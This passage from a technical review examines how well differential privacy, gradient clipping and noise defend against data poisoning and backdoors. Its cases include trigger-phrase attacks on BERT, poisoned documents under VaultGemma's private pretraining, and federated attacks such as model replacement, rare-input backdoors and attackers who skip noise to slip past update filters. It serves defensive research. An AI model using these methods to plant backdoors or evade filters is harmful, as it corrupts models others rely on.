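Five years earlier, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) had varied clipping and noise separately in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*. They used smaller models, the largest of which was BERT, with 109 million parameters. The attacker added the phrase "differential privacy" to the start of some training texts and gave them a false label. The three datasets were IMDb film reviews (25,000 training examples), DBPedia encyclopedia entries (560,000) and TREC questions (5,452).

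The table gives attack success on BERT. Xu and colleagues subtracted the error rate on the same texts without the trigger, so some values are slightly negative.

| Training method | IMDb, 100 poisons | DBPedia, 500 poisons | TREC, 25 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, C = 1 | 90.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| Clipping, C = 0.0001 | 50.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Clipping, C = 0.00001 | −0.9% | −0.2% | 100% |
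| Noise, σ = 0.005 | 90.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | −1.6% | −0.2% | 80.2% |

On IMDb and DBPedia, either clipping or noise could stop the attack. With clipping at C = 0.00001, accuracy was 99.2% on DBPedia and 84.8% on IMDb, compared with 88.2% on IMDb at C = 1. On TREC, neither defense worked without a large loss of accuracy, even though the attacker had only 25 poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because TREC questions average only 11 words, so the trigger makes up much of the text.

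The runs described as noise alone probably included some clipping, because their results at σ = 0 almost exactly match those for clipping at C = 1. This complicates the comparison from which Xu and colleagues concluded that combining clipping and noise works best. In their algorithm the noise is proportional to C, so with the same σ it is 10,000 times weaker at C = 0.0001 than at C = 1.

In some of their own experiments, clipping alone worked better than clipping with noise. On DBPedia, clipping at C = 0.001 with noise of σ = 0.005 left attack success at 44.5%, while clipping at C = 0.00001 without noise eliminated it at the same accuracy. On TREC, adding noise without changing the clipping threshold cut attack success from 95.1% to 30.8%, but lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 87.4%.

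On IMDb and DBPedia, every successful defense setting worked without meaningful privacy. Xu and colleagues report no ε, and at σ = 0.01 one clipped gradient can be 100 times the noise's standard deviation in its direction. As in *Amulet*, the protection must have come from how the model learned rather than from the formal privacy guarantee.

Slower learning could again be part of the reason. With C = 0.000001, training took 28.7 epochs on average, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training. Xu and colleagues stopped training once the model no longer improved, so training could have ended before the model learned the backdoor.

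They also chose triggers by searching for words that sharply lowered a trained model's accuracy on a target class when added to clean texts. On DBPedia, clipping at C = 0.00001 cut the ordinary trigger's success rate against a small convolutional network to 0.2%, but the chosen trigger still succeeded 98.6% of the time. Stopping it took a clipping norm a hundred times smaller. The chosen trigger had no such advantage on IMDb at that clipping norm, but the DBPedia result shows that testing with one arbitrary trigger can greatly overstate how well a defence works.

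### Private pretraining

Developers can also train a language model privately from the start. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it pretrained entirely with DP-SGD, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it doesn't cover everything one person has written or a document that spans several sequences.

That unit matters because one poisoned document can fill more than one sequence. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill at least 410 sequences. By the Gaussian approximation, VaultGemma's guarantee corresponds to a μ of about 0.33. It therefore can't rule out a rise from 1% to 50% in the probability of a mistake once an attacker controls seven or eight sequences, far fewer than 250 documents would fill. Google's published tests of VaultGemma covered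 memorised training text, not backdoors.

The number of poisons needed to plant a backdoor may not stay nearly constant under private pretraining. Training on 20 times as much text with the same batch size and σ takes 20 times as many steps, so the total noise becomes about 4.5 times as large, while the combined effect of poisons that each appear once doesn't grow. If the trainer instead uses larger batches and keeps the number of steps the same, this added protection disappears. The *Amulet* experiment used a single dataset size, so it can't show whether the number of poisons or their share of the training data matters under DP-SGD. Testing that would require repeating Souly and colleagues' experiment with per-example clipping and noise, using the same numbers of poisons in training sets of different sizes.

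## Experiments in federated training

In federated learning, the training data stays with many participants, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random subset of them. Each selected participant trains the model on local data, often for many steps, and sends back an update, which is the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

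A malicious participant can send any update, even one that no training data could have produced. In an attack called model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored model and enlarges the update to outweigh everyone else's. If 30 participants with equal amounts of data take part in a round, the server divides each update by 30, so the attacker multiplies the malicious update by 30. Late in training, the honest updates are small, so the new model is nearly identical to the attacker's.

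### Who clips and who adds the noise

With central noise, the server clips each participant's whole update Δ to a maximum length S, adds up the results and adds noise. For a round with m participants, the new weights are

w ← w + (1/m) · [ Σ Δ·min(1, S/‖Δ‖) + N(0, σ²S²I) ].

Differentially private federated training applies the DP-SGD step to each participant's update instead of each example's gradient. The privacy guarantee therefore covers everything one participant contributes, and model replacement fails because the server shrinks the attacker's enlarged update.

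With local noise, each participant runs DP-SGD on its own data before sending anything to the server. This protects individual examples, even from a curious server, but the server cannot easily check that a participant clipped and added noise.

The same ε therefore means different things in the two designs. If each participant has 100 images, a central ε of 3 limits the combined effect of all 100, while a local ε of 3 limits the effect of only one. Under group privacy, the local bound for all 100 images is an ε of 300, which is too weak to be useful.

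### Early tests of norm limits

In the first experiments, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop model replacement also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Clipping hindered it more than noise did, because model replacement depends on an update with a very large norm.

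A year later, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion. The experiments used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each, and drew 30 participants per round. One of the 30 was always malicious, which is equivalent to 3.3% of all participants being malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the server's limit on the length of updates and optimised an update to stay within it.

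In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A clipping limit of 3 therefore hardly affected honest participants, and it stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. At that limit, one attacker among 30 can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 didn't stop the attack, though adding a little Gaussian noise helped. The noise was too weak to give useful privacy. Later papers on federated learning have called this combination of clipping and weak noise "weak differential privacy". The attack also lost much of its effect when fewer than 1% of participants were malicious.

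In these experiments, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s that the attacker targeted, so their updates could repair some of the damage in every round.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) targeted inputs that honest participants are unlikely to have, so that their training would not correct the attacker's labels. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no images of those planes. The test had 200 participants, with 10 in each round and an attacker in one round out of ten. Another test used 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s.

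Wang and colleagues tested five defences, including norm clipping and weak noise, and attackers got past all of them by optimising their updates to stay within a suitable length. Across the tasks, the attack worked when only 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. It became weaker when honest participants also held the rare examples with correct labels, but remained fairly strong when they held half of them.

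Some of the attackers only poisoned their local data and then trained normally. They also got past norm clipping. Wang and colleagues think this worked because each round planted a small part of the backdoor. The attackers had to mix rare examples with ordinary ones, because rare examples alone made a weak attack.

The difference from the 2019 results probably comes more from the choice of inputs than from better optimisation. Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but it doesn't move the model back. ClipBKD, the audit attack described earlier, exploits the same limitation by pointing the poison's gradient in a direction where clean examples have little effect.

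Rare words create a similar vulnerability in text models. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tests an attack that changes only the embeddings of rare words, the vectors that represent those words inside the model. The tightest clipping and strongest noise that left accuracy on clean data intact disturbed the backdoor during training but barely changed its final success rate. Doubling the noise noticeably harmed the main task, and the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time.

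Stronger noise stopped the Southwest Airlines backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and even more on Southwest planes that honest participants had labelled correctly. Noise limits what the model learns from rare examples, whether or not their labels are correct, so a developer who suppresses backdoors this way also makes the model worse for people with unusual data.

### Local noise compared with central noise

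*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared the two designs. Its main test used 2,400 participants with 100 handwritten digits each. In each of 300 rounds, the server drew 24 participants, one of them malicious. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image 0.

| Defence | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
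|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Length limit of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Length limit of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Length limit of 5, weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Local noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

(For local noise at ε = 3, the paper also gives an accuracy of 69%.)

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of differential privacy protect better than norm limits or weak noise, but in their summary they make that comparison with a norm limit of 5. A limit of 3 protected about as well as central noise at ε = 3 and kept accuracy about 12 points higher. At an ε near 8, neither form of privacy protected better than the limit of 5. On this dataset, a well-chosen norm limit gave nearly all the protection of private training, as clipping alone had done against the four-pixel backdoor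 on MNIST.

Noise seemed to add more on the other datasets, though Naseri and colleagues report only one length limit for each. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 90% to 26% with a length limit, 14% with weak noise and 8% with central noise at ε = 2.8. On a collection of tweets, central noise at ε = 2.2 reduced attack success from 95% to 15%, but accuracy also fell from about 80% to 55%, which is little better than guessing between the two classes.

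The formal guarantee does not explain any of this protection. If every round of 24 participants includes one attacker, about 100 of the 2,400 participants are malicious, but at ε = 3 the basic bound allows just two malicious participants to raise the probability of a mistake from 1% to 50%.

As in central training, the attack grew stronger with more attackers. A second set of tests had 100 participants in every round. With 10 attackers, central noise at ε = 3 cut the success rate from 67% to 20%. With 30 attackers, local noise cut it from 97% to 35%, but accuracy on the main task fell from about 96% to 70%. With 50 attackers, the success rate was still about 47% under a length limit of 5.

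### Attackers who skip the noise

Naseri and colleagues also tested attackers who ignored the local privacy rules. When only honest participants clipped and added noise, the backdoor worked better than when no one did. Private training had weakened the honest updates, so they probably did less to counteract the malicious ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. They used 120 participants, selected 30 per round and poisoned half of each attacker's data. Honest participants ran DP-SGD with C = 10. The table gives attack success when the server used no other defence.

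| Dataset, ε and attackers per round | Attackers skip DP-SGD | Attackers apply DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1, 6 attackers | 99.7% | 77.3% |
| MNIST, ε = 5, 6 attackers | 99.95% | 96.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 5, 2 attackers | 88.9% | 40.9% |
| Tweets, ε = 1, 6 attackers | 99.7% | 98.9% |

Following the local DP-SGD protocol reduced the attackers' success by 22 points on MNIST at ε = 1 and hardly at all on the tweets. The reduction was largest when there were few attackers. Attackers who followed the protocol still usually succeeded once they made up a fifth of the participants in each round, so local DP-SGD was a weak defence against a group of that size.

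However, attackers who skip the noise are easier to catch, because many servers filter out unusual updates, and malicious updates without noise look very different from noisy honest ones. On MNIST at ε = 1, the filter DeepSight kept 4% of the updates from attackers who skipped DP-SGD, and their success rate fell to 13.3%. It kept every update from attackers who applied DP-SGD, and although the noise weakened their backdoors somewhat, they succeeded 83.5% of the time.

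Li and colleagues also show that attackers who coordinate can regain much of the effectiveness they lose to the noise and still evade most filters. Adding strong noise at the server as well reduced the success rate of such an attack from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The coordinated attack exploits the noise that participants add, so these results don't apply to systems where only the server adds noise.

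### Certificates against malicious participants

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave an early certificate for federated training. In every round, the server averages the updates as usual, then clips the weights of the whole model and adds noise to them. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and decides each prediction by a vote among them. The method needs only one training run, whereas the certificates for DP-SGD described earlier need hundreds.

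The certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same if the trigger, the change attackers make to each poisoned input, is smaller than a certain size. If all attackers behave alike, this size is inversely proportional to their number, so it is half as large for two attackers as for one. It also halves if they scale up their updates twice as much. The server clips the model rather than each update, so one participant's share of the change is unlimited, and the proof has to assume a value for how much attackers scale up their updates.

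The result also assumes that all the attackers attack in the same round, that all later training is honest, and that the loss is convex. The experiments used logistic regression, by default with one attacker among 20 participants on MNIST and on loan records, and one among 50 on a larger set of handwritten characters. They also used a constant that bounds the effect of changing an input but not its label, so the reported lengths don't fully cover an attack that changes both.

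*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested this method against a stronger backdoor. The method stopped the attack once the noise was strong enough for the certificate to cover the whole trigger, but that much noise greatly reduced accuracy.

A certificate from central differential privacy counts participants instead, and it holds for any updates they might send. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, train many private models and average their confidence in each class. Let F₁ be the average confidence in the leading class and F₂ the average confidence in its nearest rival. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious participants is below

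(1/2ε) · ln[ (F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

The MNIST experiment used only the digits 0 and 1, with 200 participants and 20 drawn per round. The best result came at ε ≈ 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, where the method certified some predictions against about 4 malicious participants, or 2% of the total, with a clean accuracy of 97%. This is close to the formula's maximum of 4.5 at this setting, which requires complete confidence in one class. With confidences of 90% and 10%, the formula certifies a prediction against only one malicious participant.

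Lowering ε further didn't help, because the extra noise made the models less confident. The best ε was smaller on harder tasks, at about 0.15 for telling planes from birds and 0.22 for classifying tweets. The certified number also fell when participants had very different kinds of data.

Tighter accounting could raise these numbers. Under the Gaussian approximation, the MNIST guarantee corresponds to a μ of about 0.3, and a prediction with 99% confidence would withstand 7 changes instead of the 3 given by the formula. However, the noise is calibrated for adding or removing a participant, so turning an honest participant into a malicious one may count as two changes, which would halve the numbers.

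Xie and colleagues used 1,000 trained models to estimate the confidences. By the simple rule they cite, using all 1,000 requires 1,000 times the privacy budget of one, so a developer can't have both the most precise certificate and the stated privacy.

They also prove a version for local noise, which counts poisoned examples instead of participants. It assumes that malicious participants run DP-SGD as instructed and corrupt only their data, so it does not cover the experiments in which attackers skip the noise.

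### What carries over to central training

In central training, the trainer computes and clips every gradient and adds all the noise, so an attacker can't skip either step. The results on participants who disobey the protocol therefore don't apply, and neither does the finding that noise hides malicious updates from filters. Enlarging an update also has no direct equivalent, because per-example clipping limits the gradient of every poisoned example.

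An attacker who poisons data must also find a valid example whose gradient causes the desired damage. Researchers can sometimes construct such an example from a harmful gradient, but its gradient doesn't match the original exactly. Bouaziz and colleagues found it harder to attack a model with poisoned images than with gradients sent directly. Success rates for attackers who send optimised updates therefore probably overstate what attackers could achieve with the same share of poisoned examples.

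The number of malicious participants doesn't convert directly into a number of poisoned examples. A participant's update combines many training steps on many examples, and the server clips it only at the end, so a participant resembles a fixed group of examples that the trainer clips together. Four malicious participants could supply hundreds of poisoned examples. Likewise, a length limit of 3 on such an update doesn't help in choosing C.

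The arithmetic of the certificates applies to central training too. If ε is defined per example, the proof that limits the effect of a few participants also limits the effect of a few examples. The assumption behind the local version holds automatically there, because the trainer runs DP-SGD.

The federated attacks most similar to central poisoning are those in which the attackers poisoned only their data and sent the updates that ordinary training produced. These attacks still planted a backdoor on rare inputs despite norm clipping. An attacker in central training can choose rare inputs just as easily, and per-example clipping has the same weakness if no clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. Tests that use common inputs, such as ordinary digits with a white pixel, may therefore make clipping look more effective than it would be against an attacker who chooses inputs carefully.
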